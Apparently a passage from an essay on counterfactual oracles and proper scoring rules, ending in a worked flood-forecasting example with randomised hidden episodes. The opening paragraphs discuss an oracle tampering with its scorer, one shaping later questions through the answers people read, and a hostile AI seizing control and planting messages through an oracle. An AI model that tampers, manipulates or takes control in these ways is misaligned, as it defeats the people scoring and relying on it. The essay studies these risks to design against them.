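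Dai replies that the scorer can be very simple. It keeps the answer in isolated memory, receives the true outcome from an independent source and calculates the distance between them. This leaves far fewer weaknesses to exploit than a human judge would. Another commenter adds that gradient descent doesn't train a model to tamper if tampering never happens during training. But a model that aims for accurate answers and a model that aims for high recorded scores behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper, so we can't tell from the scores alone which one training produced.

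Somebody else might also interfere with the outcome. In 2019 Armstrong's post *Contest* offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. One entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict a message. If the answer stays hidden, people will observe the world for a week and then write the message that would have been most useful to them at the start. The entrant noticed that a hostile AI system that took control during the week could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would pass it on to people in the world where they read the answer. A chain of such predictions could bring back messages from much further ahead. One precaution against chains, proposed in the discussion, is to stop using oracles after an erasure hides an answer until that question has an outcome. This does not protect against a hostile system that arises within a single week.

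A further assumption is that the oracle tries to score well only on its current question. People read most of its answers, so an oracle that also aimed for easier questions later could use those answers to bring them about. Hudson and Treutlein think that training may well produce models that ignore later questions, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this. Several commenters on Dai's post argue that the training method matters, because ordinary gradient descent improves only the score in the current episode, whereas selecting whole models by their performance over many episodes rewards those that make later episodes easier.

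Scientist AI, a proposed design for a predictor without goals of its own, also tries to remove such incentives through training. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor never receives a reward that depends on the effects of its predictions after deployment.

### Random actions in hidden episodes

A counterfactual oracle predicts what happens when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, including what people then choose to do. It can't predict whether a medical treatment works unless doctors give the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest*, Armstrong suggests a way to ask which research team to fund. The funder promises to pick two teams at random if the answer is erased, and to compare their results after a year.

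The same approach gives the town honest forecasts for every flood defence. For each defence a, the hydrologist reports the probability rₐ that the town will stay dry if it uses a. With probability ε, nobody reads her reports, and the town picks a defence at random, choosing a with fixed probability q(a). After the winter, it pays her S(rₐ, x)/q(a), where a is the defence it used and x is 1 if the town stayed dry and 0 if it flooded. If the town does read her reports, it chooses a defence freely, and her pay doesn't depend on the result.

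Write pₐ for the chance that the town stays dry if it takes measure a and nobody has read the reports. Her expected payment is

ε × Σ q(a) × S(rₐ; pₐ) / q(a) = ε × Σ S(rₐ; pₐ)

where the sums run over all the measures. Each term depends on one report only, and with a strictly proper score it is highest when rₐ = pₐ. She therefore does best by reporting every chance honestly. Steering the town earns her nothing, because the town doesn't pay her for the winters in which it follows her advice.

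Dividing by q(a) is the decision-market method, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* also proves strictly proper. Here the town fixes the probabilities beforehand, so the forecaster would do best to report honestly even without the division. The division only makes forecasts for rarely drawn measures matter as much as the others.

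Suppose the town hides 4% of the reports and then chooses between the embankment and dredging with equal probability. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's honest reports of 0.5 and 0.25 have an expected payment of 0.04 × (−0.25 − 0.1875) = −0.0175. Misreporting 0.2 for the embankment, which used to raise her expected payment, now lowers it to −0.0211. The difference is small because the town rarely scores her, but the town can multiply all the payments by 25 to compensate.

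The town still has to take a bad action, dredging, 2% of the time, which lowers its chance of staying dry from 0.5 to 0.495. If a region used this method in 100 similar towns, about two would dredge after a random draw, and an average of 0.5 more towns would flood. Like the manager choosing between software developers, officials would be tempted to ignore the draw, which would also spoil the forecasts. If they built embankments wherever they expected the worst floods, the hydrologist would do best by forecasting how embankments perform in those places.

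A decision market could give dredging the same 2% chance and score the forecasts every time, so hiding the forecasts wastes most of the evidence. But hiding them lets the town follow any decision rule when it does read the forecasts, and even keep the rule secret. Householders who barricade their doors after reading a forecast can't affect the payments either, whereas the joint scores that Hudson proposes still depend on forecasts that people have read. The hydrologist's figures then describe winters without barricades, so the town has to allow for the householders' reaction separately if it makes a large difference.

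The town can leave a measure out of the draw as long as it also ignores the hydrologist's forecast for that measure. If it never removes the old dam at random, she has no reason to honestly forecast the result of removing it, but she also gains nothing by lying. So the town needs to draw only from measures it would seriously consider, although some of these may turn out to be much worse than they looked.
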